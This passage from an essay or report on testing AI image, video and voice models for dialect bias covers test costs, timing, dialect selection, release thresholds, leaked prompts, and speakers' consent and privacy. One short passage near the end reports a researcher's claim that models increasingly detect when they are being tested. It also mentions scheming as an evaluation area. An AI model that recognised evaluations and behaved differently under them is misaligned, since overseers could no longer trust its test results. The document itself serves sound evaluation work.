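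Private lawsuits can both encourage and discourage testing. A company that has tested its hiring tool and fixed the problems can better defend it. But a company that finds a gap and releases the tool anyway creates evidence that applicants might obtain in court. With less pressure from federal agencies, some companies may decide that it's safer not to test. A rule requiring every developer to test and report in the same way would remove much of the advantage of not knowing.

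## Practical obstacles to testing before release

A company willing to test whether its model treats dialects differently still has to pay for the test, finish it before the release date and decide what to do about a bad result.

### What a test would cost

Testing an image generator in five dialects, with 400 matched pairs of prompts per dialect and four images per prompt, would require 16,000 images (5 × 400 × 2 × 4) for each candidate model. At one quality setting, the calculator in OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* gives a price of about 2.5 cents per image for GPT-Image-2.6, so the images would cost about $395. Adding three control versions of each prompt (a second SAE wording, an informal one and a misspelled one) would raise the total to 40,000 images and about $990. A company testing its own model pays for computing power instead of the list price, so its cost is probably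 lower.

Paying dialect speakers costs more than generating images. Zhou and colleagues spent only $327.60 on checking the prompts for *DialectGen*, paying 17 speakers $15 an hour. But the speakers only had to judge prompts that a model had written and that differed from the Standard American English version by one word, at an estimated 12 seconds per judgement. Writing natural dialect, including its grammar, takes much longer.

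The budget below assumes that a speaker takes five minutes to write a pair, two others each take a minute to check it, and everyone earns $30 an hour. If the checkers reject 36% of the pairs, as they did for *DialectGen*, speakers must write about 3,120 to get 2,000. Video costs $0.10 a second, OpenAI's price for Sora 2 in August 2026. For speech, 65 people with each of five accents and 65 with a standard accent each record 20 requests twice. The voice model costs $0.05 a minute, OpenAI's November price for GPT-Live-1 without the extra charge for the language model behind it.

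| Item | Amount | Cost | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing pairs | 3,120 pairs | $7,800 | Once |
| Checking pairs | 6,240 judgements | $3,120 | Once |
| Recording speakers | 390 people, one hour each | $11,700 | Once |
| Generating images | 16,000 images | $395 | Every candidate |
| Scoring images with GPT-6 Astra | 16,000 images, about 1,000 tokens each | $240 | Every candidate |
| People scoring a 5% sample | 2,400 ratings, 30 seconds each | $600 | Every candidate |
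| Generating video | 4,000 clips, four seconds each | $1,600 | Every candidate |
| Voice conversations | 15,600 recordings, half a minute each | $390 | Every candidate |

The total is about $25,800 for the first candidate and $3,200 for each later one. If every task took people twice as long, the first test would cost about $49,000. These figures exclude recruitment and the salaries of the engineers who run the test, which could easily double the cost.

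These are small sums for a large developer. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that one testing company would need to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to build a harder cybersecurity test. A small company that adapts an open model might struggle to pay $25,800, but several companies could share the pairs and recordings and pay only the $3,200 individually.

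### Fitting the test into a few days

Before release, time for testing is scarcer than money. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. In July 2026 some testers told Axios they were getting days instead of weeks.

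A dialect test could still fit into the time before release. OpenAI warns that complex image prompts can take up to two minutes. At that speed, generating 16,000 images would take 22 days one at a time, but less than six hours if 100 were generated at once. Video takes longer. Zhou and colleagues estimated that making 4,110 short videos with the open model Cosmos-1 would take 1,815 hours, or about 11 weeks, on one graphics processor. A developer with 100 such processors could finish in a day. The slowest work is writing the prompt pairs and recruiting speakers, which a developer can do before the candidate model exists.

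Axios reports that outside testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limits. A developer that wants an independent dialect test therefore has to give the testers more access or run their prompts for them.

Dialect tests also compete with tests for severe risks. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) as key areas for independent evaluation. A company with time for only one more test should check whether its model helps people make biological weapons, rather than whether it can draw a "sotong". But the two tests need mostly different experts, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that outside assessors can design tests in specialised fields or add capacity in busy periods. Competition is harder to avoid after a bad result,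 because the engineers who would fix the dialect problem may also be needed to fix a security problem.

A reasonable compromise is to run a small test on every release candidate and the full test on major releases. With 100 pairs per dialect and one image per prompt, the small test needs 1,000 images and costs about $25. Under the assumptions in the earlier sample-size calculation, it would reliably detect only gaps of about 11 percentage points or more in a single dialect, which would be enough to catch a serious regression. A new text encoder, prompt rewriter or safety filter should also trigger the full test, even if the company considers the release minor.

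Testing could also start earlier, during training, when developers have more ways to fix a problem. They can add dialect data then, while in the last week before release they may only be able to patch the product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need access well before the final version for a different reason, which is that a dangerous model can cause harm while only the company's staff are using it. That reason hardly applies to dialect, since a model that misunderstands Singaporean English does little damage before the public can use it.

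A fixed waiting period would protect time for testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies wait at least 10 days, and perhaps eventually 90, before using a new model internally for anything except safety testing. The proposal concerns severe risks, but even 10 days would leave time for a dialect test prepared in advance.

### Choosing varieties from an endless list

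Testing every dialect is impractical, even for a single language. Zhou and colleagues cite counts of over 160 English dialects, and an estimate that three in four English speakers have a dialect background other than standard American or British English. Generating the images for 160 dialects would cost about $12,600 at the prices above. Writing and checking the pairs would cost about $350,000, and the developer would have to find qualified speakers of every dialect.

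If a company tests the same five dialects before every release, including Indian English, buyers can see whether the new model handles Indian English better than the old one did. But developers may then work only on those five. Testing a new random sample of dialects for each release avoids this problem but makes results hard to compare over time. A model might seem to have improved only because the previous sample included a difficult dialect that the new one didn't.

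Developers can combine the two approaches by testing five core varieties and three others drawn at random from a longer list. With a list of 30 and four releases a year, a developer would test every variety within two and a half years if it didn't repeat any before the list ran out. Somebody outside the company should make the draw after training has finished, so that nobody can prepare the model for those three. If the model scored well on the core varieties but poorly on the sample, that would suggest the developer had fixed particular dialects without making the model better at dialect in general.

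The core shouldn't depend only on the number of speakers, because small communities would then only ever appear in the random sample. A company could reserve one of the five places for a smaller variety whose speakers have reported problems.

### Testing the model and testing the product

Users receive the output of a whole product, not just the model, and that product can change after the model passes its test. For example, according to OpenAI's image guide, when a developer generates images through a conversation with one of OpenAI's language models, the language model automatically revises the prompt first.

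If a service rewrites prompts before sending them to an image model, testing the image model alone would miss any errors the rewriting introduces. Zhou and colleagues point out that real systems can't reliably tell which prompts are in dialect, so a service that uses rewriting to help dialect speakers has to rewrite everyone's prompts. This can spoil prompts that need no translation. When a language model replaced "pani puri", the name of an Indian snack, with "a type of spicy Indian street food", the image generator drew market stalls and left out the snack.

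Testing the model alone still helps find the cause of a problem. A developer can send the same pairs to the image model directly and through the conversational service, then compare the gaps. If the gap is 10 points for the model and 15 for the service, the surrounding components probably account for the other 5. OpenAI's service returns the revised prompt with the picture, and when it blocks a request, the error message can show whether the input or the output triggered the filter. An outside tester could use this information to tell whether a dialect prompt failed because of the rewriter, the text filter or the image filter.

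Voice products have similar extra components. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, Lin and colleagues explain that a voice system has to decide when a speaker has finished, and can cut off people who pause mid-sentence. Their examples are people with cognitive difficulties, but speakers of a variety with different pausing habits might have the same problem. Testers would miss this if they gave the model complete recordings. The paper also cites evidence that phone compression degrades women's speech more than men's, so a bank that uses a voice model on its phone line should test it over the phone.

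Products also change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* lists a version of that model dated September 8, 2026, and by mid-November the company's guide covered version 2.6. OpenAI lets customers keep using a dated version, so testers can repeat a test on the same image model, but the filters and the prompt rewriter may still change. OpenAI also shut down gpt-image-1, its best-performing model in the *DialectGen* results, 18 months after releasing it.

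A developer should therefore test the model during development and the product just before release, then repeat the small $25 test afterwards. Running it every week would cost about $1,300 a year. At a 5% significance threshold, it would also produce two or three false alarms a year for each dialect, so the developer should follow up an apparent drop with a full test before withdrawing an update. These tests can't show what real users ask for or how they react to failures, so the developer also needs a way for users to report problems.

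### Which results should stop a release

There is no agreed threshold for how large a performance gap between dialects should block a release. One option is a maximum drop of 15% in the score for any dialect compared with Standard American English. This gives developers a clear target, but the choice of prompts can decide whether a model passes. On short prompts, gpt-image-1 would have failed this standard for African American English, Chicano English and Indian English, with drops of about 26% in each. On long prompts, it would have failed only for Indian English, with a drop of 16%. The standard also needs a minimum score, because otherwise a developer could shrink the gap by making the model worse in Standard American English.

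Another option is to require that each version be no worse than the last. This avoids arguments about an ideal number and would catch sudden regressions. But "worse" can mean lower quality for dialect speakers or a wider gap between them and SAE speakers, and one can improve while the other worsens. The table compares two of OpenAI's image generators on AAE prompts, without prompt rewriting for the older one.

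| AAE prompts | DALL-E 3 score | gpt-image-1 score | DALL-E 3 drop from SAE | gpt-image-1 drop from SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 67.1 | 65.5 | 19% | 26% |
| Long | 77.8 | 78.3 | 9% | 14% |

On short prompts, gpt-image-1 produced worse pictures than before for users of African American English (AAE), and the gap between them and users of Standard American English (SAE) grew. On long prompts, AAE users got slightly better pictures than before, but the gap grew because SAE users gained more. Blocking a release only because the gap grew would deny both groups an improvement. It makes more sense to block a release when the dialect score clearly falls, and to require an explanation and a plan when only the gap grows.

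A rule that each version must score no worse than the last allows any gap that existed when the rule was adopted to remain. Because scores vary by chance, the rule must also allow small drops, which can add up. If each of ten successive versions loses one point, the last scores ten points below the original even though every version passed. Comparing each version with the best earlier one prevents this.

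The third option is to publish the results and let customers decide. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that use it. If all developers published results from the same test, those companies could choose a model with smaller gaps. Disclosure is the easiest rule to introduce, but it does little for a person whose bank or employer has already chosen the model.

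A workable policy would combine these options according to the type of output. Developers could publish every result and apply the no-worse rule to accuracy and image content. They could also set a pass mark for refusals of harmless requests, since people largely agree on what counts as a fault there. People disagree more about the skin tones shown in images, so for now developers may be able to agree only to disclose those results.

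A failed test doesn't have to delay the whole model. A company could release a voice assistant but withhold a feature that scores job interviews, or it could restore an older filter. It might also have good reason to release a model that fails, for example if it fixes a dangerous security flaw. In that case, the company should publish the failed result and a date for the repair.

### Leaked prompts and tuning to the test

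Once researchers publish test prompts, developers may train on them, deliberately or by collecting them from the web. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. Dialect tests face this risk because researchers have published the prompts for *DialectGen* and several similar tests.

Training a model on dialect words is legitimate in itself. If a model learns that "brinjal" means eggplant, Indian users benefit. But after such training, as with Zhou and colleagues' repaired text encoder, the score is no longer a good estimate of how the model handles words outside the test.

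The usual remedy is to keep some prompts private. An outside organisation could hold them and compare a model's scores on the public and private sets. If the two sets were equally difficult and a model lost 5 points to dialect on the public pairs but 20 on the private ones, tuning to the public set would be a likely explanation. The tester has to send the private prompts to the developer's system, so the contract should forbid the developer from storing them or using them for training. Replacing a quarter of the 2,000 pairs each year would cost about $2,700 and limit the damage from any leak.

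Keeping a test secret doesn't help if a model can detect that it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that models are increasingly learning to do so. A model that detects two nearly identical job applications might rate them equally because of the similarity. Testers can reduce this risk by sending each application in a separate conversation and making it look like an ordinary request.

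### Consent, pay and profiling

Recordings of speech need more protection than written prompts. Lin and colleagues explain that speech carries a person's identity, accent, emotions and words in the same signal, so removing one can damage the others. A company that anonymizes a recording therefore can't be confident that the accent will survive. Lin and colleagues also describe companies using actors' voices without permission to make clones that compete with the actors for work.

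Speakers should know whether the company will use their recordings only for testing or also to train models or create synthetic voices. The company should get separate consent and pay extra for each of those additional uses, because they can give it a lasting product. Speakers should also be able to withdraw. If a speaker withdraws, the company can delete their recordings and recalculate earlier scores without them, which is easy if the test analyses each speaker separately.

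Paying by the task can hide low wages. Zhou and colleagues' figures imply about 5 cents per judgement, which comes to $15 an hour for someone who takes 12 seconds on each but only $9 for someone who takes 20. Paying by the task also rewards people for rushing the judgements the test depends on, so paying for time is better for both the speakers and the data.

A larger danger is that companies might use software to label the dialect of every user's messages so they can compare refusal rates by dialect after release. Dialect is linked to ethnicity, region and class, so advertisers, employers or the police could later use those labels.

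The labels would also often be wrong. Suppose 5% of users speak a certain dialect, and the software classifies 95% of speakers and 95% of non-speakers correctly. Among 10,000 users, it would correctly label 475 of the 500 speakers but mislabel 475 of the 9,500 non-speakers as speakers, so half of the people with the label wouldn't speak the dialect.

Tests with matched pairs don't require classifying users by dialect, because the tester already knows the dialect of every prompt. To get evidence from real use, a company could pay volunteers who describe their own dialect and agree to share their conversations. Volunteers may not be typical users, but this is a smaller problem than secretly classifying everybody else.

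### Whether general progress will close the gaps

A sceptic could object that the test will soon be unnecessary because better models will understand every dialect. Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI's image generators have improved overall at handling dialect, and its moderation service showed no rise in false positives on dialect prompts.

A sceptic can also argue that the number of failures matters more than the gap. Suppose a model fails on 20% of SAE requests and 30% of dialect requests, and a later model fails on 2% and 3%. The later model still fails dialect speakers 50% more often, but their failures per 1,000 requests have fallen from 300 to 30. Closing the gap in the first model would have prevented only 100 of those 300 failures, so general progress would have helped dialect speakers more than a repair aimed at dialect.

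But this argument works only if progress benefits dialect speakers, and the results for Stable Diffusion, GPT-5.5 and speech recognisers show that it often hasn't.

In the text experiments, better understanding of dialect didn't reduce covert prejudice, so a developer who waits for general progress might end up with a model that understands dialects but still stereotypes their speakers.

The newest image generators may no longer perform worse on dialect prompts than on standard English ones, but no dialect results have been published for them. A developer could check a new model by generating one image for each of the 4,200 prompts in *DialectGen*, which would cost about $104.
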